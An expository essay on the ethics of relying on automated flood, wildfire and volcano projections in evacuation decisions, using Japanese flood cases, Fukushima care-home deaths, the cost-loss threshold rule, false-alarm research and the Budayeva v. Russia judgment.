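# The Ethics of Relying on Automated Projections in Evacuation Decisions

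## How do automated projections enter a decision to evacuate?

An evacuation moves people out of a hazard's reach, usually because a public authority has advised or ordered them to leave. The authority can rarely wait safely until the water or fire is in sight, so it acts on a projection, a computer's estimate of where, when and how severely the hazard will strike. Some projections come from physical models, which calculate how water, air or flame will move, and some from statistical models of past events. A growing number come from AI, software that learns patterns from data. Officials rely on a projection when they act on it without independently verifying it. They delegate when they let a system, or a rule agreed beforehand, settle part of a decision that is theirs to make.

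Officials can hurt people whether or not they order an evacuation. Those who stay may drown or burn, and those who leave may lose income or care, or be harmed on the way. The easiest way to see how much computers already shape this decision is to look at a single flood.

### One flood, from rain gauge to siren

In late July 2020 a stalled rain front soaked Yamagata Prefecture in northern Japan. Five stations recorded their highest daily rainfall ever on 28 July, according to the Yamagata Local Meteorological Office's *梅雨前線による大雨* (2020), and by the 29th the Mogami River had overflowed along its middle course. Two municipalities on the river, Oishida and Higashine, handled their evacuations differently.

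The process starts with gauges that record the river's level and radar that tracks the rain. Nobody decides anything about evacuation at this stage, but the land ministry and the prefecture chose long before which streams would have gauges.

A model then combines these readings with the expected rainfall to forecast river levels. Engineers choose the model, but it can run without them. Akita Prefecture, for example, ordered a system that takes in weather data automatically around the clock and forecasts levels six hours ahead, according to Hitachi's *日立、秋田県から河川水位や洪水を24時間連続リアルタイムで予測するシステムを受注* (2024). Six hours is also the longest notice that Japan's official flood forecasts give, as JSTnews reported in *洪水を72時間前に予測し、被害を最小限に抑制* (2026). In Oishida, at 12:30 on 28 July, a ministry system forecast that the river would rise above 17 metres early the next morning. Town officials used that figure,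 together with records of past floods, to bring their evacuation notices forward. They issued the order, with a siren, at 19:30, and water came over the left bank at about 00:10. *令和2年7月豪雨による山形県内の対応* (佐藤, 2020), a university survey of the response, gives these times.

Next, officials have to work out whom the water will reach. They commonly use a printed hazard map, which combines the flooding from every place where a levee might break and so overstates the extent of any single flood. The land ministry (MLIT) says in *IDR4Mの全国展開の加速化プロジェクト* (2025) that this leads to evacuation orders so broad that residents do not sense the urgency. Newer software instead overlays the forecast flooding on population and road data.

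A forecast leads to an order only when it meets a threshold, the probability or severity at which officials are to act. Each Japanese municipality writes its own criteria, and the Cabinet Office's *避難情報等について* (2026) supplies reference points. The Basic Act on Disaster Management gives the decision to the municipality and its head. After the public alert, residents make their own decisions. The head of one riverside district in Oishida told Sato that he took the first notice for "the usual thing". When he saw debris in the water, he went round the houses about three times, and by 18:00 all nine households were at the shelter. At 22:00 a man in his nineties and his son went home.

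*Aiming for Zero Evacuation Delays via Flood Predictions and Evacuation Orders* (Ikarashi, 2023), an article for Hitachi, reports that the city of Higashine held back its evacuation order because the Mogami River had not reached the level in the city's criteria. Neighbouring municipalities had already told people to leave, and Higashine's residents asked why they had heard nothing. Then the readings jumped, and the city hurriedly issued its order after dark. The swollen Mogami pushed water back up a tributary, the Shiromizu, whose levee broke. Nobody in the city died. The city's rule was wrong for this flood because it was based on the main river and the flood was on a tributary. Across the prefecture, the flood damaged 777 homes, according to Yamagata Prefecture's *令和２年７月豪雨に係る被害状況について*, and caused one serious injury. The prefecture's *７月27日からの大雨に係る被害状況等について* (2020) identifies the victim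 as a woman in her nineties who broke her leg in a fall while evacuating.

Hitachi's *日立と山形県東根市、総合治水対策として、リアルタイム洪水予測と避難・緊急活動へのシミュレーション技術活用に関する共同研究で有効性を確認* (2022) describes a test, run from June to September 2022, in which the company and the city of Higashine simulated the flood of July 2020. They used DioVISTA/Flood, a simulator of river flow and flooding rather than an AI system, with data for the main river and its tributaries and the rainfall forecasts from the time. The simulation predicted the flooding in Higashine about a day and a half ahead. The team also checked the map computed from data available six hours before the flood against the government mapping agency's estimate of the flooded area, in 25-metre squares. The simulator had marked 97% of the area that flooded, but only 56% of the area it marked did flood. When the team replaced the forecast rain with the rain that actually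 fell, that share rose to 78%, so about half of the wrongly marked area was due to the weather forecast.

These are good figures, but they cover a single past flood and come from the company that sells the software. They measure how well the map performed, not whether the city would have ordered people out sooner if it had used it. Hitachi's Takashi Matsui also concedes that predicting exactly where levees will break would be difficult "even if we had 100 years", and a levee break contributed to the flooding in Higashine. According to Hitachi's *日立、気象庁から「洪水予報業務」の許可を取得* (2025), the weather agency found in February 2025 that the system's forecasting method and accuracy met the required technical standards. It licensed the company to forecast flooded areas and depths for Higashine, but only for customers under contract, not the general public.

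### What a forecast can get wrong

Hitachi's percentages measure two kinds of error by land area rather than by number of events. The 44% of the marked area that stayed dry corresponds to false alarms, which are evacuations or warnings after which the hazard does not strike. The 3% of the flooded area that the simulator left unmarked corresponds to missed events, in which the hazard strikes people whom nobody told to leave.

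DioVISTA's map marked each square as wet or dry. A probability forecast instead gives the chance of an event, such as a 30% chance that the river will top its levee tonight. One night's outcome cannot show that a 30% forecast was wrong, but the outcomes of many nights can show whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. The invented figures below cover forty nights and compare a town that evacuates when the forecast reaches 50% with one that evacuates at 30%.

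| Forecast chance of flood | Nights with this forecast | Nights it flooded | Town evacuating at 50% | Town evacuating at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 false alarms | 2 false alarms |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 3 missed events | 7 false alarms |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 1 missed event | 1 missed event |
| All | 40 | 12 | 2 false alarms, 4 missed events | 9 false alarms, 1 missed event |

Even with perfect calibration, both towns miss some events and raise some false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% results in three fewer missed events and seven more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how each kind of error affects the people concerned, and improving the calibration would not settle it.

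### Four degrees of reliance

Officials can rely on a projection to different degrees. At the least, it informs an official, who considers it alongside other evidence and decides what to do. Software can also turn it into a recommended order, which the official accepts, changes or rejects. A projection triggers action when a rule agreed in advance ties the action to a threshold and people carry it out with little or no further deliberation, as when some aid agencies release cash in response to a flood forecast. Software can also send an alert with no human step, as Google's earthquake alert system does for phones.

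Japan's IDR4M (Integrated-system of Disaster Reduction for Municipalities) gives municipalities both information and recommendations. Mitani (三谷, 2023), who was in charge of bringing the system into use, describes its risk map in *市町村災害対応統合システムの開発*. The map is divided into 250-metre squares, updated every ten minutes, and shows risk up to twelve hours ahead. *Overview of IDR4M*, from NIED, the national disaster research institute, gives six hours instead. The risk in each square combines the hazard with the vulnerability of the people there, which the developers estimate from factors such as the distance to a shelter and the number of older residents.

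Several of the system's parts are AI. A full physical calculation of a flood is too slow to run live, so the developers trained a faster model on the physical model's results. Another model learned from experts' readings of the terrain to find hollows where slopes may fail, and a third estimates how long people need to reach a shelter. Mitani reports 98% accuracy for the flood model. That figure appears to measure agreement with the physical model, so it would not count the physical model's own errors.

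Besides providing this information, IDR4M groups the squares into the districts for which a town issues orders, often school catchments, and suggests an alert level for each. The component that makes these suggestions was trained on simulated damage, and the developers then adjusted it in workshops where local staff worked through past disasters and explained their choices. After the Kakogawa workshop, the developers changed how the system accounts for older people. A suggested level therefore reflects a judgement people made well before the storm about how much weight to give a frail resident's slower escape.

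The mayor still issues the order. In Katori, a city in Chiba Prefecture, staff saw at about nine in the morning on 8 August 2021, with a typhoon near, that IDR4M projected parts of the city would reach the level for evacuating older people in four hours. The weather agency issued its heavy-rain warning at 13:36, and the city told older residents to leave at 14:50. Mitani counts the four hours as time gained for preparation, which seems fair. The notice came after the official warning, so the staff relied on the projection to prepare, where a mistake does little harm. Mitani also lists fourteen cases, by town and month, in which towns used the system in real storms. The town issued a notice in six of them. The list does not record where flooding followed, so nobody can use it to count false alarms or missed events.

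Uptake has been slow, which the land ministry attributes to cost and to a risk index that municipal staff find hard to understand. By April 2025 its trials covered 16 river basins and 150 municipalities, but no river in them had risen far enough that season to call for an evacuation order, so the ministry had to test the system's usefulness on floods elsewhere. From fiscal 2026 it planned to offer a simpler product nationwide, a map of where water would spread within six hours if the river broke its banks. The map covers only water, so officials who use it must consider frail residents separately. This is more work, but it also returns that judgement to someone whom residents can question.

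Ladris Prime goes further towards recommending evacuation orders, by its vendor's account. Ladris (2026), a company that sells emergency-planning software in the United States, announced on 23 July that Prime uses live wildfire data to continuously calculate a sequence of evacuation orders for the incident commander, the officer in charge of the response. The company calls the system "autonomous" but says that a commander reviews and issues every action it recommends, and that it does not communicate directly with field units. It says a small group of government partners is using Prime now, ahead of a wider release for the 2027 fire season. Ladris calls this period calibration, which seems to mean tuning the models, and its announcement contains no figures on how good the recommended orders have been.

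Unlike a map, an evacuation sequence ranks neighbourhoods, and this ranking determines who waits when the roads cannot carry everyone at once. A commander with only minutes to decide can more easily reject the whole sequence than find out why it puts one street before another.

### Japan's alert levels, and how a warning becomes a trigger

Since 29 May 2026, Japan's warnings for river flooding, heavy rain, landslides and storm surges have carried the same five numbers as municipal evacuation notices. A table in Osaka Regional Meteorological Observatory's *防災気象情報の改善について* (2026) shows that the old scheme used different names for equally serious information about different hazards. The pairing below follows the Japan Meteorological Agency's *防災気象情報が令和8年5月下旬から大きく変わります* (2026).

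| Level | Weather warning | Municipality's notice | What residents should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early warning information | None | Be ready for worse weather |
| 2 | Advisory | None | Check hazard map and route |
| 3 | Warning | Evacuation of older people and others | Leave now if you need more time |
| 4 | Danger warning (a new name) | Evacuation order | Everyone leaves dangerous places |
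| 5 | Emergency warning | Emergency safety measures | Protect your life at once; safe evacuation may be impossible |

The agency officially classes the weather warning as reference information, and the Osaka observatory describes municipalities as judging "comprehensively" with its help. In practice, the matching numbers make it easy to treat the warning as something closer to a trigger. Hida City's *新しい防災気象情報*, a chart from a city in Gifu Prefecture, puts the Level 4 danger warning directly beside the issuing of an evacuation order. The chart does not forbid the mayor to depart from it, but a mayor who does so will have to explain why, while one who follows it probably will not.

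The agency's own thresholds therefore matter more than "reference information" suggests. They are fixed rules about measured and forecast conditions, with no AI in the rules themselves. Japan Meteorological Agency's *新たな防災気象情報の発表基準等を公表します* (2026) sets out how the agency reset them for the new scheme. For the Level 4 heavy-rain warning, it removed places where nobody needs to evacuate. For landslides, it now issues a Level 3 warning only if it expects conditions to reach the Level 4 criterion, which it says greatly reduces false alarms compared with the old heavy-rain warning. Level 3 is the point at which older and disabled people should go. In towns that follow the agency's levels, their early start in a landslide now depends on a projection that conditions will get worse, and they may lose it if that projection is too low.

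### Four senses of "responsible"

When an evacuation order comes late or proves unnecessary, people ask who was responsible, and they may mean any of four things. Causal responsibility means having helped bring about the outcome, and a river or a computer model can have it as well as a person. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as a mayor's duty to decide whether to order an evacuation. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for what one did, which normally requires that one could have known better and acted otherwise. Legal responsibility means being answerable under the law, through punishment, compensation or a court order.

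The four need not fall on the same person. In Higashine, the city's water-level criteria helped cause the late order, and the head of the city was responsible for deciding. Whether anyone there deserves blame depends largely on whether the staff could have foreseen water backing up the Shiromizu. Hitachi's licence has since added another role. The company must use forecasting methods that meet the weather agency's technical standards, while the city must still decide whether to evacuate.

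## Which mistake is worse, evacuating people needlessly or leaving them exposed?

Whether three fewer missed events are worth seven more false alarms, as in the forty-night example, depends on how much harm each one does. Victims of a missed event drown or burn, while a false alarm often means just a night in a school gymnasium for healthy people with cars. But for frail people, the evacuation can be deadlier than the hazard.

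### Deaths from the move itself

More than 150,000 people left their homes after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Over 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon afterwards, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. They died after staff hurried them onto buses and their treatment stopped, not from radiation. In one group of patients who left nearby hospitals between 15 and 26 March, 48% had died by the end of the year. These patients were already ill, though, so that figure alone doesn't show how many would have died if they had stayed.

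Care homes allow a better comparison because they had kept records for years before the accident. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers five homes in the city of Minamisoma. Of the 328 people living in them on 11 March, 75 died over the following months, a death rate 2.68 times that of the previous five years. At the old rate about 28 would have died, so there were about 47 excess deaths.

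Nobody had ordered these homes to evacuate. They were between 20 and 30 km from the plant, where the government told people to shelter indoors and let them leave if they wished. The homes evacuated because people feared radiation and because food, fuel and medical supplies were running short.

Residents of three of the homes travelled 300 km or more without government help, then slept on thin floor mattresses and went three days without medical supplies. A fourth home had suitable vehicles and government support, yet 25 of its 69 residents died. At the fifth, 6 of 87 died, which was about its usual rate, but it was a rehabilitation home with its own medical service, and its residents may already have been stronger. Distance had no measurable effect on the death rate. The first move was about twice as deadly as later ones, perhaps partly because the weakest residents died before a second.

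Every home in this study evacuated, so the earthquake, the cold and the shortages could explain some of the deaths. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, therefore added two homes in the city of Soma that did not evacuate. In the ninety days after the disaster, survival fell by about 21 percentage points in the evacuated homes and by about 8 points in the homes that stayed. In ninety ordinary days, it fell by about 3 points in both groups. The evacuation and the problems that came with it therefore probably killed about 13 of every 100 evacuated residents within three months.

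Murakami and colleagues also compared these deaths with the radiation that the evacuees avoided, by counting days of life lost. In the hurried evacuation, 191 residents lost about 11,000 days in total. If the residents and 184 staff had stayed and each received 100 millisieverts in the first year, the top of the international band for emergencies, they would have lost about 5,800 days to radiation. At 20 millisieverts, the level at which Japan ordered people out, they would have lost 1,100. If the homes had waited ninety days for somewhere ready to receive them, the extra radiation would have led to a loss of 27 days. This last figure counts only radiation, so it optimistically assumes that a well-prepared move kills nobody. The study's other assumptions make its conclusion harder to reach, because the team set the harm of evacuation low and the harm of radiation high.

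This comparison relies on hindsight. In mid-March 2011 no care-home manager knew how much more the reactors would release, and people still dispute whether officials should have used SPEEDI, the government's system for projecting the plume. The managers may have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. Still, they could have foreseen some of the harm without knowing anything about the reactors, because frail people do badly when they arrive at a place with no beds or medicine.

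Hurricanes have produced the same pattern. In September 2005 more than two million people fled the Texas coast ahead of Hurricane Rita, and traffic stood still for hours in the heat. A bus carrying care-home residents caught fire near Dallas, and 23 people died. About a hundred deaths have been linked to the evacuation, far more than wind and water caused in the state. In Hurricanes Katrina, Rita, Gustav and Ike, nursing-home residents who evacuated were more likely to die than those who stayed, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. But staying is safer only if the building keeps working. The same paper describes a Florida nursing home that came through Hurricane Irma in 2017 otherwise unharmed but lost power to its air conditioning, and 12 residents died.

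### Japan's rule for staying indoors

Japan's nuclear regulator revised its guidelines in 2025 with Fukushima in mind. The guidelines already told people within about 5 km of a plant to leave before any release. People between 5 and 30 km away were to shelter indoors first, but The Japan Times reported that the guidelines did not specify how long they should stay inside or when officials should lift the order. Under the revision, the government decides around the third day whether sheltering should continue. Residents may go outside during that time if the plant has released nothing, and officials may lift the order once no radioactive air remains nearby. These details come from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's news item *NRA Partially Revises Nuclear Disaster Response Guidelines* (2025).

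The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, justified the three-day limit by citing residents' psychological stress, international standards and the usual size of emergency stockpiles. He also said Fukushima had shown that unplanned evacuation can damage health. Local governments objected to an earlier draft, and the expert team then added a daily review after the third day.

The Minamisoma nursing homes would fall in this sheltering zone today. They evacuated partly because supplies ran out, so telling residents of homes like these to stay protects them only if someone delivers food, fuel and medicine before the stockpile is gone.

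### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple way to weigh these harms, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard strikes, *L* the harm if it strikes while people are at home, *C* the expected harm of evacuating, and *e* the share of *L* that evacuation prevents.

If people stay, the expected harm is *pL*. If they leave, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because they suffer the harm of the move and, if the hazard comes, the part of *L* that evacuation fails to prevent. Leaving is better when

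*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides gives *C* < *peL*, and so

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose that evacuating a town would kill 2 people, that a flood would kill 100 if everyone stayed, and that evacuation would prevent 80% of those deaths. Evacuating would then lower the expected number of deaths if the probability of a flood is above 2 / (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%.

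| True chance of flood | Expected deaths if people stay | Expected deaths if people leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 30% | 30 | 8 |

Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of flooding when the true chance is 5%. Officials who follow the rule keep people at home, because they expect 2 deaths that way and 2.4 if people leave. The expected toll is actually 5 deaths if people stay and 3 if they leave, so the model's error causes two more deaths on average. If the same model gave 10% when the truth was 30%, the error would be much larger but would do no harm, since both figures are well above the threshold. Officials therefore need to know how well calibrated a model is near their own threshold, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that. Calibration is hard to check for rare events. Over a hundred nights with a 2% forecast, a calibrated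 model implies about two floods. Five floods would suggest that the model was badly wrong, but chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

In the example, failing to evacuate before a flood is 39 times as bad as evacuating needlessly. A needless evacuation kills 2 people. A flood kills 100 people if they stay home and 22 if they leave, so failing to evacuate causes 78 more deaths. A threshold of 2.5% therefore means accepting 39 needless evacuations for every one that was needed.

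The answer reverses for a care home. Suppose a hurried move would kill 13 of 100 frail residents, as in the Fukushima estimate, and the flood would kill 50 if they stayed. If evacuation again prevents 80% of the flood deaths, their threshold is 13/40, or about 33%. Evacuating the whole town at a 10% chance of flooding would therefore make most people safer but put the care home's residents in more danger. Japan's alert levels seem to contradict this calculation, because they send older people out first, while the danger is less certain. Leaving early makes sense if the extra hours reduce *C* by giving staff time to find suitable vehicles and a destination with beds, but not if staff spend those hours waiting for a bus.

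Most versions of the rule leave out *e*, which amounts to wrongly assuming that evacuation works perfectly. According to *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy*, about half of the people who drowned in the 2012 storm were in flooded homes in areas already under mandatory evacuation orders.

The threshold for ordering an evacuation stays the same if a fixed share of people ignore the order. Roulston and Smith (2004) added a compliance rate to the rule, the probability that people act on a warning. People who ignore an order get no protection from it but also avoid the harm of moving, so a fixed rate reduces the order's expected benefit and harm by the same proportion. The threshold has to change only if false alarms themselves reduce compliance, which is the subject of the tornado studies below.

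### The rule with a real AI model

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a machine-learning model that uses seismic records to estimate how likely a volcano is to erupt within 48 hours. The study tested the model on past data from five volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, it estimates that acting on the model would have avoided about 90% of the losses, with 40 false alarms. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, it estimates a reduction of about 36%. The paper concludes that warning systems should concentrate on reducing missed eruptions, even if that makes them somewhat less accurate.

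I expect this to hold for a volcano that hikers and tourists can avoid, but I am less sure that it applies to towns. The Ontake result is based on a single eruption, closing a hiking trail costs little, and the calculation assumes that closure removes all danger to life.

The Whakaari threshold also shows how easily officials could misuse such a model. The most valuable threshold was a score of 0.89, which looks like an 89% chance of eruption, but Ardid and colleagues call the score a "likelihood proxy". On one set of their cost figures, a false alarm costs $0.5 million and a missed eruption costs an average of $4 million (one in five costs $20 million), so a calibrated probability of about 12.5% would justify closing the island. An official who treated the score as a probability and compared it with 12.5% would close the island far too often.

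### What the rule leaves out

The calculation counts a death on an evacuation bus and a death in a flooded house equally. Many moral philosophers hold that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one. On that view, the death on the bus is worse, because officials put the patient on the bus but did not cause the flood. Someone who accepts this could give deaths from the evacuation more weight. Counting them double would double the threshold in the invented town to 5%.

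I doubt the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it should count for that much here. A mayor's job is to protect residents, so failing to warn them is a breach of duty rather than merely a failure to help. The distinction also matters less when the same person faces both risks, because an evacuation that improves her chances does not sacrifice her for anybody else. It matters much more when one order covers everyone and the frail bear most of the risk of a move that mainly benefits the healthy.

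Orders also involve coercion. A warning lets people weigh their own risks, but officials may enforce an order by sending police to people's doors or closing the road home. Some legal systems let people refuse an order, but even there, officials who compel people need a better justification than officials who advise them, and *C* does not account for this.

Evacuees can also lose their homes and income. The 2010 eruption of Merapi in Indonesia forced 400,000 people to leave, and many of them never went back. Near the Copahue volcano, on the border between Chile and Argentina, people have to move their livestock as well as themselves. Officials can add lost homes and income to *C*, but then they have to decide how much lost income equals a death. Long displacement can also kill people. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that nearly 1,500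 evacuees over 65 died about a year after the Fukushima accident from the strain of their changed living conditions.

The costs of a needless evacuation often fall on people who gain little from the decision. At Whakaari, tour operators and their customers lose money in a false alarm, while a missed eruption can kill visitors and guides. Adding up all the costs can make a threshold look fair even when the same group bears the losses every time. Compensation would help, and would also make it easier for officials to act early, since the people who lose income would have less reason to press them to wait.

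Finally, the rule treats the decision as a choice between leaving now and never leaving. Officials can usually wait for a better forecast, but people need time to get out. When wildfire reached Fort McMurray, Canada, in 2016, the authorities had to temporarily close one of the two main roads. One evacuee in *The Experience and Perceived Consequences of the 2016 Fort McMurray Fires* took almost five hours to make a drive that normally takes 45 minutes.

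In the invented town, evacuating now, at a 5% chance of flood, leads to 3 expected deaths. Suppose that a forecast six hours later will show either no danger, with a probability of 80%, or a 25% chance of flood. If the town waits, it will need to evacuate only in the second case. If the roads are by then so full that evacuation prevents only 40% of flood deaths, evacuating leads to 17 expected deaths. Since this case has a probability of 20%, waiting leads to an average of 3.4 deaths, and the town should leave now. If evacuation would still prevent 60% of flood deaths, the average is 2.4 and the town should wait. The choice depends on how quickly the roads fill, which a better flood model would not predict.

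### Is the threshold a scientific question?

Every number in the calculation except *p* depends partly on what people value. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists also make value judgements as part of their work as scientists. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, a company should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in going beyond the evidence.

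Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. This is appealing for evacuation decisions because a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of flooding does not have to know how many care homes are in the valley. The same forecast would lead a town with a threshold of 2.5% to evacuate but not a care home with a threshold of 33%. A forecaster who only issues a warning applies one threshold to both, and may not have considered the care home.

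Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 5%, a scientist has to accept that the probability is 5%, and that too could be wrong. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours. Someone has to judge the borderline slides before anyone can report a probability, and overcounting tumours has different consequences for public health and industry than undercounting them.

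Flood and eruption models contain many such borderline choices, from the weight that IDR4M gives to older residents to the amount of water that makes a square "wet" on Hitachi's map. Another is the value assigned to a life. Ardid and colleagues cite official values of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. Using the American figure would justify closing the same volcano at a lower probability of eruption. They add that this makes little practical difference in their case, because many thresholds do about equally well.

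I think Jeffrey is right that forecasters should hand over probabilities, and Rudner and Douglas are right that those probabilities will never be free of value judgements. Jeffrey's advice is also hard to follow under pressure, because a mayor at two in the morning wants a level from one to five, and a level already has a threshold built into it. An agency that publishes levels should also publish the probabilities behind them and the harms it considered when setting them, so that a town with many care homes can see that the level was not designed for it.

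### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Officials often also defend a high threshold by saying that people stop listening after too many false alarms. This would be a serious concern if true, because at the invented town's threshold of 2.5%, up to 39 in 40 evacuations would be needless. In 2026 hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated before a large swell that then did limited damage, and people asked in the press and on social media whether the warning had been an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) comment in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* that research generally finds people still respond to later warnings, provided they understand the basis for them.

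Most of the detailed evidence concerns tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different rates of false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. False alarms and the length of warning affected casualties about equally, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not save lives just by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse. This is strong evidence of a problem in areas with many false alarms, but it does not show how people there responded to warnings.

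Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 storms and found that people in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to protect themselves. By my reading of their coefficient, a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

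People did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% of those surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50%, and people who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who have not noticed them. The counties may also have differed in other ways, and there were only 17 storms to compare, regardless of how many people were surveyed. Only 11% of those called took part. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution.

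Later work has not settled whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought there were more false alarms were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice when nothing happens. But PreventionWeb reports a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms did contribute to people ignoring weather warnings.

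Some of the disagreement may come from treating all false alarms alike. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. About 7% thought of a test or a faulty siren. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, sirens repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real: "I just don't trust it anymore." She is one person, but her reasoning is sound, because a broken siren is no evidence of danger. A well-founded forecast of a flood that then misses the town is different. People who know why officials acted have less reason to discount the next warning.

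People often cite Montecito, California, as proof that false alarms kill. In December 2017 the Thomas Fire burned the slopes above the town, and many residents spent days or weeks away from home. On 9 January 2018 heavy rain brought mud and boulders down from the burned hills before dawn, and 23 people died. Many residents had stayed home, and commentators blamed "evacuation fatigue".

But the fire had been real, so the earlier evacuation was not a false alarm in the usual sense. People who have just come home after weeks away may be worn out or unable to afford another hotel, without having lost any trust in officials. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review, also allows for this explanation, since evacuating is itself exhausting. The county had ordered only the people nearest the hills to leave and advised those lower down to consider it. Press accounts placed many of the dead in the lower area,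 where they had disobeyed no order. For them, Montecito was closer to a missed event, and a higher threshold for evacuation would have made it worse.

If false alarms do make later evacuations less effective, officials can count that among the harms of evacuating. Suppose each false alarm in the invented town leads to one more death in the next flood. The harm of a needless evacuation then rises from 2 deaths to 3, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%. Roulston and Smith also find that the best threshold can be higher than the simple rule implies if false alarms reduce compliance. But an effect of this size does not justify waiting until a flood is more likely than not. Each false alarm would have to cause nearly 80 deaths in later floods to raise the threshold to 50%.

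Officials can also reduce the harm from false alarms without issuing fewer of them. Eaves and colleagues want agencies to publish a review after each event and to involve communities in setting the thresholds, so that residents of a place like Wellington can see why an evacuation was reasonable even though the waves did little damage. Ardid and colleagues suggest keeping an alert in place until the model's score has stayed low for several days, so that the alert doesn't repeatedly switch on and off. At Whakaari, this would have meant being on alert for 118 of 1,645 days, and the alert would already have been in place before the December 2019 eruption.

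## What is owed to people whose homes are at risk?

A town can set the best possible evacuation threshold and still wrong some of its residents, for example by never telling them why they had to leave, or by ordering out a man who uses a wheelchair and sending nobody to help him. People have claims on officials that a sum of expected deaths leaves out. The law recognises some of these claims. The leading case comes from a town in the Caucasus where officials had no forecast because they had ignored repeated requests to watch the river.

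### The mudslide at Tyrnauz

Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people, lies on two mountain streams that carry mud down almost every year. In early 1999 the authorities opened a dam upstream to hold the mud back, but a mudslide seriously damaged the dam that August. Ten days later the Mountain Institute, the state agency that monitored such hazards, asked the regional government for repairs and an early warning system. In January 2000 it wrote that rebuilding the dam looked unfeasible for the moment, so the only way to avoid casualties was to set up observation posts and warn people. It asked again on 7 July, but nobody set up the posts.

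Mud reached the town at about 11 p.m. on 18 July, and the loudspeaker warnings began only afterwards. By morning the mud had gone down, the water, gas and electricity were back on, and people went home. At 1 p.m. a more powerful mudslide destroyed the dam and swept the wreckage into the town, where it brought down part of a nine-storey block of flats. Vladimir Budayev, aged 47, died while helping his wife's parents escape. The official death toll was eight. Prosecutors opened no criminal investigation, and a local court held that nobody could have predicted or stopped a flow four times as large as the dam could hold.

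Budayev's widow and five other residents then won their case at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the court held that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, obliges states to take appropriate steps to protect life as well as to refrain from killing. States must have effective laws and institutions, inform the public about life-threatening emergencies, and investigate independently when people die. They may choose how to meet these duties, and the court would not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on them, especially where the danger comes from the weather rather than something people built.

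But Russia gave no reason for ignoring the institute, and it had taken no other measures. Without observation posts, officials could not estimate when a mudslide would come or how strong it would be. The government claimed that residents had gone home in breach of an evacuation order, but it could not explain how it had publicised one. The judges found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect the town and by failing to investigate, but that it had not violated the right to property. According to Caucasian Knot's *European Court obliges Russia to pay for consequences of mudslide in Kabardino-Balkaria*, the six applicants received a total of €85,000.

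Projections matter here because such duties arise when the authorities knew or ought to have known of a risk, as Stoyanova explains in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*. A government cannot plead ignorance if it chose not to look for risks, and one that has bought a flood model would presumably find it hard to argue that it didn't know what the model projected. The judgment gives less guidance on uncertain forecasts, because the judges tied the duty to an imminent and "clearly identifiable" hazard, especially a recurring one, and did not say how probable it had to be. A 5% forecast for a town that has never flooded would be a much harder case than Tyrnauz, which had a broken dam and written warnings from its own experts.

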